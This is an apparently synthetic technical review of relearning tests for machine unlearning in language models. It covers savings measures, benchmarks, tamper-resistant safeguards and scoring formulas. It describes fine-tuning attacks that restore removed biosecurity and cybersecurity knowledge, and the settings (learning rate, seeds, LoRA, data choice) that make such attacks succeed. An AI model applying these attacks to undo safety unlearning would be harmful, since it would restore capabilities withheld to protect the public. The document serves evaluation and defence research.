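# Relearning curves and the area under them as measures of knowledge retained after unlearning

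## What a relearning test is meant to show

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as though it had been trained without some of its data. Much of the early interest came from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that their personal data be erased, and deleting a record from a database achieves little if a model trained on that record can still reproduce it. Developers of language models have since taken up unlearning for safety too, hoping to remove knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

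A relearning test is one way to check whether unlearning worked. An evaluator briefly retrains the unlearned model on the material it should have lost, or on something close to it, and records how fast performance returns. A plot of performance against training steps is called a relearning curve. A curve that rises quickly can mean that the model still had the knowledge, but it may also mean that the material was easy to learn.

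*Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual set-up, which splits the training data in two. The forget set holds the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set holds everything else. Training on both gives the original model. An unlearning method takes that model and the forget set and returns an unlearned model, ideally indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Retraining a large language model from scratch is prohibitively expensive, so most methods instead fine-tune the existing model, which means training it further on a comparatively small dataset. Fine-tuning, which the relearning run also uses, changes the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine what the network computes.

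### Suppression and removal

Suppose a developer trains a language model on biographies of an invented novelist, Ilse Marrand, which say she was born in Tartu. The model answers "Tartu" when asked where Marrand was born. After the developer applies an unlearning method, the model says it does not know or names another city.

The fine-tuning may have erased the link between Marrand and Tartu from the model's weights (removal), or it may have left the link intact and added something that stops the model from expressing it (suppression). The developer asked only one question, and the model would answer it the same way in both cases.

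An evaluator can try to tell them apart by rewording the question, translating it, or offering a choice of four cities. If "Tartu" turns up, the model was suppressing it. If it doesn't, the evaluator has learned little, because nobody can try every prompt. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) makes this point with the example of a language model that other researchers had made unlearn the Harry Potter books. Lynch and colleagues later got information about the books out of it in several ways, including changing the format of the questions. A relearning test changes the model's weights instead of the prompt.

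Deeb and Roger also give an exact definition of removal. Imagine that the biographies had put Marrand's birth in Riga. If the unlearning really removed the fact, the weights afterwards would be no different in any predictable way, apart from the ordinary randomness of training. Write *Y* for the correct answer, *θ* for the weights after the original training and *U* for the unlearning process. Then *U* has removed the fact if and only if

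I(*U*(*θ*), *Y*) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity helps in guessing another. The definition covers only facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge. (If the biographies call Marrand an Estonian novelist, and the model keeps that, Tartu becomes a decent guess.) No one can compute this quantity directly for a real language model, so in practice every test looks for a symptom of leftover information. Fast relearning is one candidate symptom.

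### Methods and benchmarks that recur

Most experiments on relearning use some of the same few unlearning methods:

- Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, changing the weights at each step so that the loss (the model's error) on the forget set goes up.
- Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with normal training on the retain set. It minimises −*L*(forget) + *α* *L*(retain), where *α* sets how much the retained material counts.
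- NPO, negative preference optimization, treats the forget-set answers as ones to avoid and lowers their probability relative to the original model. Its push weakens as the probability falls, so it damages the rest of the model less readily than gradient ascent does.
- RMU, representation misdirection for unlearning, perturbs the model's internal activations in a few layers when a prompt touches the forgotten topic, and preserves them for other prompts.
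- SCRUB trains a copy of the original model to disagree with it on the forget set and to agree with it on the retain set.

None of these objectives contains a term for information left in the weights. Each one specifies a change in outputs or activations, which training can achieve by suppressing the knowledge or by removing it. So even before testing an unlearned model, there is reason to suspect that it retains the knowledge.

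Two benchmarks come up constantly in unlearning research. TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A researcher fine-tunes a model on all of them and then tries to make it forget some. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for dangerous knowledge. An important difference for relearning tests is how hard it is to produce a model that never learned the material. With TOFU, anyone can do this by leaving an author out of the fine-tuning. Models learn the knowledge behind WMDP in pretraining, the long first phase of training on enormous amounts of text, so removing it would require filtering that text and training again from scratch, which almost no one can do.

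### Savings in human memory

The idea behind relearning tests is much older than neural networks. Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), reported experiments on his own memory, mostly with lists of nonsense syllables. He wanted to measure memories that a recall test misses. Roediger (1985) retells Ebbinghaus's example of someone who learns a poem by heart and half a year later cannot recall it, however hard they try. A recall test gives that memory a score of zero, even though the person may learn the poem faster the second time.

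His procedure, in the description by Roediger (1990), was to record the number of trials, or the time, that a learner needed for one perfect recitation, and then to repeat the whole process later. Savings is the share of the original effort that the learner is spared:

savings = (first learning − relearning) / first learning × 100%

If a list took 20 repetitions to learn and 12 to relearn, savings is (20 − 12) / 20, or 40%. The learner doesn't have to remember seeing the list, which is why MacLeod, in *The Six R's of Remembering*, calls savings the first implicit measure of memory.

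The formula has a weakness that also applies to machines, because its baseline is the same learner's first attempt. Someone who has spent months learning lists may have become better at learning lists, and would then need fewer repetitions even for a list they had completely forgotten. Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues (2021) report a similar effect in *Two case studies of very long-term retention*. After 22 years, one of the team returned to a laboratory task in which he had searched displays for particular shapes. He had kept most of his skill with the original shapes, but he also did better with a completely new set than he had at the start of his original training. The team attributed this to his having learned how to do the task in general.

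Thomas Nelson found a way around this in the 1970s. He had people learn pairs of a number and a noun, such as 27–house (MacLeod's example in *When Learning Met Memory*). Some weeks later he tested their memory. He left some of the pairs they had missed unchanged and reshuffled the others, so that old numbers went with different old nouns. Everyone then studied the pairs again. The numbers and nouns were equally familiar in both sets and only the links differed, so any advantage for the unchanged pairs had to come from memory of the links. In 1978 Nelson reported such an advantage even for pairs that people had neither recalled nor recognised.

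Groninger and Groninger (1980), in *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures*, suspected that Nelson's design favoured savings. His participants had practised for a recall test, and he measured savings by recall too, so only the recognition test differed from what they had practised. The Groningers instead had 35 students learn 20 pairs to a recognition standard and return two to four weeks later. For pairs that the students could neither recall nor recognise, one further study trial brought recall to 38.3% when the pair was unchanged and 25.3% when it was reshuffled. When the students had unlimited time to answer, the gap narrowed to 38.3% against 31.3%. MacLeod's *Forgotten but not gone* (1988) returned to the question with pictures as well as words. Maxcey and colleagues cite it alongside Nelson and the Groningers as evidence that relearning can detect memories that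 a recognition test misses.

A student who remembered nothing about the links would still have scored about 25%, because a single look at a pair is often enough to learn it. Ordinary new learning therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds of the apparent recovery of 38.3%, and savings account for the other 13 points. The learnability of the material is how fast a learner with no earlier exposure would pick it up, and it contributes to any relearning score.

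### Savings in neural networks

By the late 1980s psychologists were using small neural networks as models of human learning, and McCloskey and Cohen had found that a network that learned one set of sums and then a second set lost the first almost entirely. They called this catastrophic interference. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastropic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, asked whether the first set was really gone. To find out, they used savings, a measure from research on human memory of how much faster something is relearned than it was first learned.

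Their network had 50 hidden units. They trained it for 40 epochs (passes through the set) on sums involving 1, then for another 40 on sums involving 2. In an initial replication of the original finding, five epochs on the sums involving 2 cut the average number of correct answers on the sums involving 1 from 16 out of 16 to 2.8. For the savings test, they then trained the network on a mixture of the sums involving 1 and sums involving 3, which it had not seen before. If it had retained nothing of the sums involving 1, it should have learned both kinds at the same rate.

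Hetherington and Seidenberg illustrated rapid relearning with a network whose accuracy on the old sums climbed from 12.5% to 86.3% after three epochs of retraining. That jump alone would have been poor evidence of a surviving memory, because over the first five epochs the network did about as well on the new sums. Only over 25 epochs did it do better on the old sums, by a clear and statistically significant margin. They also trained a fresh network on both sets from the start and found no significant difference, so the two sets were about equally hard. The gap between old and new sums therefore shows that the original network had retained something.

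Savings became a standard measure of forgetting in this field, and every researcher whose work *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* summarises used it. It appeared again in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (Davidson and Mozer, 2019), which trained an image network on ten related yes-or-no questions about pictures, adding one question at a time while still practising the old ones. Each time the network went back to an old question, it needed fewer examples to regain 95% accuracy. From the third question on, it also learned new questions faster and faster. Under Ebbinghaus's formula, the whole improvement on an old question would count as memory of that question, but part of it may come from the network having got better at questions of this type.

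### Relearn time in machine unlearning

Unlearning researchers adopted the idea around 2020 as "relearn time", the number of fine-tuning steps or epochs an unlearned model needs to return to a set level of performance on the forget set. Deeb and Roger trace it from two 2020 papers by Golatkar and colleagues and a 2023 paper by Tarun and colleagues, all on image models, to Lynch and colleagues, who in 2024 included it among eight tests for unlearning in language models. All of these researchers counted quick recovery against the unlearning method.

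Deeb and Roger are wary of relearn time as a measure, mainly because it is meaningful only when compared with the learning time of a model that never trained on the material. That comparison is hard to get for language models because pretraining is so expensive. The problem was less pressing for the earlier work on image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain without the forget set. Deeb and Roger add that some methods deliberately make fine-tuning slower or harder, so they could produce a long relearn time without removing any knowledge.

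Whether a bare relearn time really means nothing depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

### Two questions for one curve

People use relearning curves to answer two separate questions. The security question is how easily someone can restore the unlearned ability, and the retention question is whether the earlier training still helps the model relearn it.

Take the security question, and suppose a company releases a model's weights after unlearning some dangerous skill. An attacker who can restore the skill in ten minutes of fine-tuning is a problem, and it makes no difference to the victims whether those ten minutes revived old knowledge or taught the skill afresh. Learnability counts here in full. A bare relearn time is informative too, provided that the relearning run resembles what an attacker could do. (For a single fact the question is usually idle. Anyone able to train the model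 on Marrand's birthplace knows the birthplace already. It has more force for broad skills, and for facts that the attacker does not have.)

A bad result on the security question doesn't always mean the unlearning method failed. If a model that never saw the material learns it just as fast, even perfect unlearning would not have made the attacker's job harder, and the developer needs some other protection.

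The retention question matters to a person who asked for their data to be deleted, or to a researcher who claims that a method removes knowledge. They want to know how much of the recovery is due to the earlier training. Learnability confounds that measurement, so they have to subtract what a model without that training would have learned. On this question, Deeb and Roger's complaint is correct, and a relearn time without that comparison shows very little.

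The two questions have different answers in one recent experiment. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught invented facts to a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. For each fact, one version of the model trained on the fact itself, while a control version trained on the same name and answer in separate statements, never on the link between them. This control is similar to Nelson's reshuffled pairs. Both versions then trained on the same stream of new facts, with no unlearning method, until the original facts were partly forgotten. When Zhou taught each fact again, the version that had originally trained on it needed about 0.7 fewer training updates than the control. Facts from a separate pool that the model had never trained on took a median of 3.7 to 4.0 updates to learn, so the earlier training reduced the updates needed by about 18%.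 Zhou treats that percentage as a secondary estimate because the comparison uses different facts. All of these results come from one model.

Earlier training still helped after much of the visible memory had faded, so some knowledge was retained. The difference hardly matters for security, because anyone who can run three updates can run four.

The retention question also supplies a working definition of retained knowledge, which is whatever is left of earlier training on some material that makes it quicker to relearn than it would be for a matched model that never saw it. "Matched" means alike in everything else that affects learning speed, such as size, other training and familiarity with the names and the question format. Like Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, this definition compares the model with one that had a different past, but it is narrower. Traces of Tartu could remain in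 the weights without making Tartu any quicker to relearn, and they would then count as information that the unlearning failed to remove but not as retained knowledge. A method that obstructs fine-tuning could also cancel out a real head start, so that the unlearned model relearned no faster than the matched one, or even more slowly, with the link to Tartu still in its weights.

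## Setting up the relearning run

A relearning curve can rise slowly because of how the run was set up. Suppose an evaluator retrains the unlearned model on Ilse Marrand's biographies for 20 steps, and the model still doesn't answer "Tartu". The curve would be flat if the link between Marrand and Tartu were gone from the weights, but also if the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, were too low for any model to learn anything in 20 steps.

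Mistakes in setting up the relearning run mostly make unlearning look better than it is, because a badly chosen run is much more likely to miss a fast recovery than to produce a false one. An easy precaution is to try the run on a model that never saw the material. If that model hasn't learned the facts by the end, the run is too weak to test for retained knowledge.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried a wide range of settings. They were testing TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a method that tries to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. During training, TAR repeatedly simulates a 64-step attack on the model and adjusts the weights so that the attack does less well. The team applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with about 8 billion weights, and then attacked the result with much longer runs. The 26 attacks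 on the biosecurity safeguard differed as follows:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Training text | forget-set text, unseen text on the same subject, retain-set text, or forget-set text followed by retain-set text |
| Weights trained | all of them, or small adapters |
| Optimiser | AdamW, Schedule-Free AdamW, Adadelta, SGD with Nesterov momentum |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 2 × 10⁻⁵ or 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
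| Schedule | no warm-up, 30 steps of warm-up, or SGDR (which lowers the rate and resets it repeatedly) |
| Batch size | 32, 64 or 128 |
| Steps | 500 |
| Seeds | three per attack |

The team mostly changed one or two settings at a time, so even 26 attacks cover a small part of the possible combinations.

### The examples

Training on the whole forget set gives the model its best chance both to recover the facts and to learn them from scratch. Leaving the tested facts out of the training data makes it easier to tell recovery from new learning. Text on the same subject from another source is closer to what an attacker would have. Unrelated text is the least likely to bring the facts back, but a recovery is then easier to interpret, because the model can't have learned, for example, biology facts from arithmetic exercises.

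The number of relearning examples can change which unlearning method looks worse. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) made two small language models, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5, unlearn facts about celebrities. They then retrained each model on a tenth of the forget set, about three questions, and tested it on the rest. On Llama, the model unlearned with gradient ascent answered 68% of the remaining questions correctly, and the RMU model answered 53%. After retraining on three tenths of the forget set, the RMU model scored 76% and the gradient ascent model 73%.

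They also retrained the models on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses. For gradient ascent, this brought back far less than the three celebrity questions had on Llama (17% against 68%), but more on Qwen (64% against 53%). So related data doesn't always make the stronger test.

### All the weights, or adapters

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million entries, a rank-16 LoRA adapter has about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Training fewer parameters saves a lot of memory, so an attacker with modest hardware would probably use LoRA.

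Full fine-tuning is the safer default for measuring retention, because an adapter might fail to restore knowledge only because it has too few trainable parameters. For testing security, it makes sense to run both full fine-tuning and adapters. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance to LoRA attacks was uneven, and all the attacks simulated during TAR's training changed the full set of weights.

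Full fine-tuning and adapter training seem to undo unlearning in a similar way. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared full fine-tuning with adapters of rank 8 to 64 on four unlearning methods, and in every case the same directions in the model's internal activations recovered the most. But adapters often need a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, so slow relearning by an adapter at a rate chosen for full fine-tuning is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

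### Optimiser and learning rate

The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. AdamW rescales the gradients, so each weight moves by roughly the learning rate whether its gradient is large or small. The same learning rate therefore produces very different runs under the two optimisers.

This affects how much credit TAR deserves for resisting some of the 26 attacks. Adadelta normally runs with a learning rate near 1, so at 2 × 10⁻⁵ it probably barely changed the weights. The SGD attacks may have been weak for a similar reason. Even the unlearning methods TAR was meant to improve on resisted a few of the attacks.

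AdamW also keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares. If the evaluator carries these over from the unlearning phase, they keep moving the weights in the unlearning direction for the first few steps, which delays relearning on the curve. Released models usually include the weights but not these averages. The run should start with an empty optimiser state for every model in the comparison.

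A learning rate that is too low hardly moves the weights, and one that is too high damages the model so badly that it answers nothing correctly. Either result can look like successful unlearning. The best rate may also differ from one unlearned model to the next, so using a single rate for all of them can favour one method by accident.

Yang and colleagues deal with this by taking the worst case over a grid. They retrain each model on the celebrity questions at 10⁻⁵, 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁶, and report the highest forget-set accuracy reached at any point in the retraining. For the Alpaca data they use 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷. They repeat each attack three times and average the results. The grid came from a pilot in which they attacked models unlearned with gradient ascent and gradient difference, so it may suit other methods less well. If the worst result falls at the edge of a grid, a worse one may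 lie outside it.

The highest of several noisy scores is biased upwards, and the forget set here has only about 33 questions. On 30 questions with three options each, a model that guesses scores 33% on average, with a standard deviation of almost 9 points. The best of many evaluations can easily overshoot the model's true accuracy by that much. An evaluator can avoid this bias by using half of the questions to choose the learning rate and the step, then reporting the score on the other half.

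The worst case is the right summary for security, since an attacker can try several learning rates and keep the best result. To measure retained knowledge, the comparison model has to go through the same grid of learning rates and the same selection. Otherwise the unlearned model gets more chances to do well.

Warm-up, which is easy to overlook, raises the learning rate gradually from zero and can make training more stable. With 30 steps of linear warm-up, though, the learning rates of the first ten steps add up to less than a fifth of what they would without it, so a model that could have recovered in five steps will look much slower.

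### Batch size, steps and evaluation points

Batch size is the number of examples in each step. A run of 500 steps covers 2,000 examples at batch size 4 and 32,000 at batch size 64, many of them repeats if the dataset is small. A curve plotted against steps therefore depends on the batch size, and readers need to know both the batch size and the number of steps. With a very small forget set, such as the 40 questions that Yang and colleagues used from TOFU, one large batch can contain everything the model is supposed to relearn.

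The run also has to be long enough. Xiao and colleagues give a theoretical reason why some unlearning may take much longer to undo. They treat the model's activations as a set of independent directions, some of which vary a lot between texts and some very little. In a simplified linear account of fine-tuning, the share of the unlearning that *T* steps undo along direction *k* is roughly

1 − exp(−*c* *σ*²*T*),

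where *σ*² is the variance of the activations along that direction and *c* is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to recover. Most existing methods mainly change the high-variance directions, which relearning restores quickly. A method that works on the low-variance ones could look permanent in a short run when it is only slow to undo. Xiao and colleagues argue that much of this change would survive even a very long run, because training on related examples gives no consistent push along those directions. That argument needs the further assumption that low-variance directions hold details peculiar to single examples.

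When recovery is fast, most of the information is at the start of the curve. Suppose two models recover as 1 − exp(−*T*/5) and 1 − exp(−*T*/10) after *T* steps, so the first recovers twice as fast. After 5 steps they have recovered 63% and 39%. After 50 steps both are above 99%, and an evaluator who first measures recovery at step 50 will judge them equal.

Relearning can happen very early in a real run. When Tamirisa and colleagues attacked a model that had unlearned biosecurity material through an older method, LLMU, the loss fell to the level associated with recovered knowledge in under 20 steps of a 1,000-step run. In Zhou's experiment, the savings came to less than one update. It therefore makes sense to test the model before the run, after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, and less often after that. Smoothing can also destroy information about relearning speed. Xiao and colleagues average accuracy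 over windows of ten epochs in a 100-epoch run and report the highest average. This gives a steadier estimate of peak accuracy but shows almost nothing about how fast the model reached it.

### Seeds, and a safeguard that held for 500 steps

The seed controls the random parts of a run, chiefly the order of the examples, and it turned out to matter for TAR.

TAR resisted the 26 attacks much better than earlier methods. On WMDP's biosecurity questions, where guessing scores 25%, the original model scored 70.5%. TAR lowered this to 28.1%, and the average after the attacks was still only 35.2%. RMU started at a similar 31.2% but rose to 64.9%.

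Tamirisa and colleagues report that Qi and colleagues, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), then found that TAR's robustness at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the training data. Tamirisa and colleagues traced their own earlier, more uniform results to a fault in a software library, which had replaced their chosen seeds with a default one, so the attacks used data orders that TAR had already encountered in training. After fixing this, they repeated a 1,000-step attack with five different data orders. The five loss curves stayed on the same high plateau for about 500 steps and then began to diverge.

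An evaluator who stopped at 500 steps would have seen a flat line in all five runs. An evaluator who ran 1,000 steps with a single seed could have concluded that TAR held or that it was failing, depending on the seed. The team did find that resistance at 500 steps was consistent across data orders for nearly all their attacks, and 500 steps is far more than the 64 that TAR had trained against. But the plateau was partly a product of that training, since it ended sooner when the team simulated shorter attacks.

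An attacker needs only one attack that works, and averaging over seeds or attacks can hide it. If one of the 26 attacks had restored the model to 70% and the other 25 had left it near 34%, the average would still have been about 35%.

TAR's results also depended on which attacks its developers knew about. An earlier version was not trained against attacks that mix forget-set and retain-set text, and two such attacks brought it to 58.7% on average. After the team added a 64-step mixed attack to TAR's training, the same two attacks reached only 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. Repairing a known weakness is sensible, but results on those two attacks then become a poor predictor of how the safeguard would handle a new one, so an evaluator should withhold some attack settings from the developer.

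Evaluators should fix the run's settings before they see any results. With this many settings, almost any method will look strong in some runs and weak in others. An evaluator who stops when the curve looks flat, or raises the learning rate until some knowledge returns, is in effect choosing the conclusion. The settings can be tuned beforehand on a separate model and separate facts. If an unplanned attack later works, it is still evidence about security, and the evaluator can report it as a later addition.

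### What to score

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but counting correct answers can miss gradual change. Suppose the correct answer is "Tartu", and the model's probability for it rises from 5% to 40% while "Riga" stays at 45%. The model still picks "Riga" and scores zero. Xiao and colleagues instead average the probability the model assigns to the correct option, which would show the increase.

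Free-text answers are closer to how people use a language model, and they test whether it can produce a fact without seeing it among the options, but they are harder to mark. For TOFU, Yang and colleagues use ROUGE-L recall, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer in the same order. They also paired questions with the wrong answers and found an average score of 0.197, so a model can score about 0.2 without knowing any of the facts.

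The chance baseline for their celebrity questions is less obvious. The team attacked and tested only on questions that the unlearned model had got wrong, so every model started at 0%. But each question has three options, so a model that guessed afresh after retraining would score about 33%. Llama unlearned with gradient difference rose from 0% to exactly 33% after training on Alpaca, which could be guessing.

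A model can also choose the correct option without giving reasoning that supports it. An independent auditor tested six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and restored much of the lost WMDP biosecurity score in two of them, RMU and a variant of it, by deleting one direction from their activations, without retraining. The auditor then had the two models write out their answers to a sample of the questions they now got right. The reasoning supported the chosen option in 40% of the recovered answers from the RMU model and 47% from the variant. In the rest, the text contradicted the option or gave it no support.

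These percentages don't mean that more than half of the recovery was false, because even on questions that the same two models had answered correctly all along, only 63% and 60% of the answers had sound reasoning. Much of the unsound reasoning therefore came from damage to the models. The samples were also small, although an even smaller, unblinded check after fine-tuning gave similar results. Still, a multiple-choice score can overstate how much usable knowledge has come back. The probability of the right answer works well for drawing the curve, and a sample of written answers at the start and end will show whether the curve reflects knowledge a user could get out of the model.

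### Checking for a broken model

Unlearning sometimes damages a model so badly that it fails at everything. Retraining may then restore the model's general abilities, and its score on the forgotten material will rise with them.

The auditor also fine-tuned the six models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The table shows two of the results.

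| Unlearning method | WMDP biosecurity, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% → 69.5% | 62.5% → 59.2% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% → 54.1% | 24.9% → 54.7% |

The RMU model regained almost all of the original 73.2% on biosecurity while its general score fell slightly, which is good evidence of suppression. The gradient-difference model started at chance on both tests, and its two scores rose by the same amount. Its gain on biosecurity therefore gives little reason to think that the unlearning had hidden biosecurity knowledge in particular.

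A general benchmark can miss damage to knowledge close to the forgotten topic. When Yang and colleagues applied gradient ascent to Qwen, its average on five general tests barely changed, from 55.5% to 53.6%. But its accuracy on celebrity facts it was supposed to keep fell from 74.8% to 36.2%, where guessing would give about 33%. When this model later regained 64% of its forgotten facts from training on Alpaca, some of the recovery may have been a general repair of its knowledge of celebrities, or of its ability to answer questions in that format. An evaluator therefore needs to test both the retain set and general ability.

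The checks have to continue during the run, because retraining can break a model too. Tamirisa and colleagues found that when TAR kept accuracy on the forgotten subject low after an attack, accuracy on retained subjects was also low. They consider this acceptable because it is up to the attacker to preserve the rest of the model. That is reasonable for security, since a broken model is of little use to an attacker, but it doesn't settle how much knowledge was retained. A model that can no longer answer anything will fail on biosecurity questions whether or not the knowledge is still in its weights.

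### Starting from the same accuracy

Two unlearned models may also start the run with different accuracy. Many papers report the relearning gap, which is accuracy after the run minus accuracy before it. A model that starts lower can show a larger gap even if both models reach the same final accuracy.

Xiao and colleagues had this problem with their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which steers unlearning towards the low-variance directions. They added it to an existing method and compared the two versions on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. For a second comparison, they saved both models after every epoch of unlearning, ran the relearning attack on each copy, and picked a pair with almost the same starting accuracy. The "after" scores are for facts they left out of the retraining data.

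| Comparison | Version | Before | After | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched | without MCU | 20.2% | 37.2% | 17.0 |
| Unmatched | with MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 5.7 |
| Matched | without MCU | 23.6% | 38.9% | 15.3 |
| Matched | with MCU | 23.9% | 32.6% | 8.7 |

MCU shrinks the gap by 11.3 points in the unmatched comparison but by only 6.6 with matched starts, so around two-fifths of its apparent advantage disappears. The difference in final accuracy hardly changes (5.6 points unmatched and 6.3 matched), which makes final accuracy the more dependable figure here. On the biosecurity questions, the two versions already started within a point of each other, and matching left MCU's advantage in the gap at 4.0 points.

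The 20.2% also needs scrutiny, because guessing among four options gives 25%. A model that reliably puts less than a quarter of its probability on the right answer still distinguishes it from the others. The rise to 25% is then a return to guessing, but the gap includes it as recovered knowledge.

Equal forget accuracy is not enough if one of the models is broken, so Xiao and colleagues also kept the matched pairs close on general damage, measured by loss on a sample of Wikipedia text. The drawback of matching is that every saved copy needs its own relearning run. It takes less compute to stop each unlearning method when it reaches a shared forget score, as Yang and colleagues do, and then check the retain and general scores.

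### A protocol

1. Decide whether the test is about security or retention. For security, use data that an attacker could get. For retention, use the forget set or part of it.
2. Save several copies of each unlearned model. Compare copies with nearly the same forget accuracy, and set aside any whose retain or general score has collapsed.
3. Tune the run on a model that never saw the material, with facts that are not in the test. Use at least three learning rates spanning a factor of ten, and widen the range if the fastest learning happens at either end.
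4. Write down every setting before running the test, including the score, the number of steps and the rule for combining runs. A reasonable default is full fine-tuning with AdamW, an empty optimiser state and no warm-up. For security, add a LoRA run with its own learning rates.
5. Test each model before the run, after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and every 50 steps from then on.
6. Use at least five seeds, and confirm that they really produce different data orders.
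7. Put every model through the same runs, including one that never saw the material.
8. Record the retain score and a general benchmark alongside the forget score, and read a sample of written answers from before and after the run.
9. Publish all the curves. For security, lead with the strongest recovery that left the model usable. For retention, lead with the average over seeds and its spread.

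## Turning the curve into a number

Twenty unlearning methods are easier to compare with one number for each than with twenty curves. But any single number loses some of the information in the curve, and which model appears to have retained more knowledge can depend on how that number is calculated.

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator compares three models. A and B are unlearned versions of the same original model, and C was never trained on the forget set. The evaluator gives all three the same 64-step relearning run and rescales their scores so that 0 is each model's starting score and 1 is the original model's score.

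| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| C | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Model A recovers half of its lost performance in two steps and then almost stops improving. Model B hardly improves for the first four steps but eventually recovers fully. Model C had nothing to recover, so its curve shows how fast a model learns the material for the first time.

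### Gain over the run

The simplest summary is the relearning gap, which is the score after relearning minus the score before. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports this gap for unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. The gap was 27.4 percentage points for the RMU version and 30.2 for a version made with an adaptive form of RMU.

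In the same test, some models gained little or nothing because unlearning had barely changed them, so they had almost nothing to relearn. Others gained little or nothing because they had lost general abilities that a modest amount of retraining didn't restore. A small gain can therefore have either of these causes, or it can mean that the knowledge was really removed. Checking the starting score and a general benchmark is usually enough to rule out the first two explanations.

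The gain also depends on when the run stops. At step 8, A has gained 0.62 and B 0.20, but by step 64, A has gained 0.65 and B 1.00.

Evaluators often divide the gain by the amount the model had lost, which gives a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (after − before) / (original − before)

The independent auditor's RMU model regained 41.4 of the 45.1 points it had lost on biosecurity questions, a recovery rate of 92%. Recovery rates make it easier to compare benchmarks with different score ranges. But if unlearning lowers the score by only two points, a one-point fluctuation in the relearned score changes the recovery rate by 50 percentage points.

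### Gain relative to a model that never saw the material

Neither the gain nor the recovery rate accounts for how easily the material is learned. An evaluator can correct for this by running the same relearning on a model that was never exposed to the material and comparing the two gains.

*UNO* (2025) measures the fraction of a model's generated images that a classifier assigns to the forgotten class, before the relearning attack and after 50 updates. It then divides the unlearned model's change by the change in a model retrained without that class. A ratio above 1 means that the unlearned model recovered more than the retrained one learned. Every unlearned model had a ratio below 1 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and above 1 on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. An evaluator who tested only on MNIST would have concluded that all the methods resisted relearning.

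Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, turn the fraction upside down and cap it:

R = min(gain of retrained model / gain of unlearned model, 1)

R measures how reliable a metric is for evaluating unlearned models, not how well a model has unlearned. Suppose a metric such as ROUGE gives an unlearned model a low score, which suggests that the model has forgotten the material. If that score then rises much faster during relearning than a retrained model's score does, the low score was misleading, and R is close to 0.

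The team calculated R for 12 metrics on TOFU, using a pool of about 400 unlearned versions of a small Llama model. For each metric, they left out versions that had lost more than 20% of their general usefulness and versions that didn't qualify as unlearned under the metric being tested. Paraphrased probability, the probability of a reworded correct answer, had an R of 0.98. Extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer's opening a model needs before it can complete the rest, scored 0.68. ROUGE scored 0.48, and truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer, scored 0.43. The size of the apparent excess therefore depends heavily on which metric the evaluator plots, even before anyone chooses how to summarize the curve.

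The cap at 1 hides unusually slow relearning. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, object to measures that count change in only one direction. Their main example is compression. Storing a model's weights at lower precision can make it write worse, which lowers its ROUGE score whatever it knows, and Dorna and colleagues' companion measure for compression treats that fall as perfect stability. For relearning, Lee and colleagues propose a symmetric score:

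R = 1 − |*g*ᵤ − *g*ᵣ| / (|*g*ᵤ| + |*g*ᵣ|)

Here *g*ᵤ is the gain of the unlearned model and *g*ᵣ is the gain of the retrained model. The next table applies both formulas to a case where the retrained model gains 10 points.

| Gain of unlearned model | Capped ratio | Symmetric score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| −5 | −2 | 0 |

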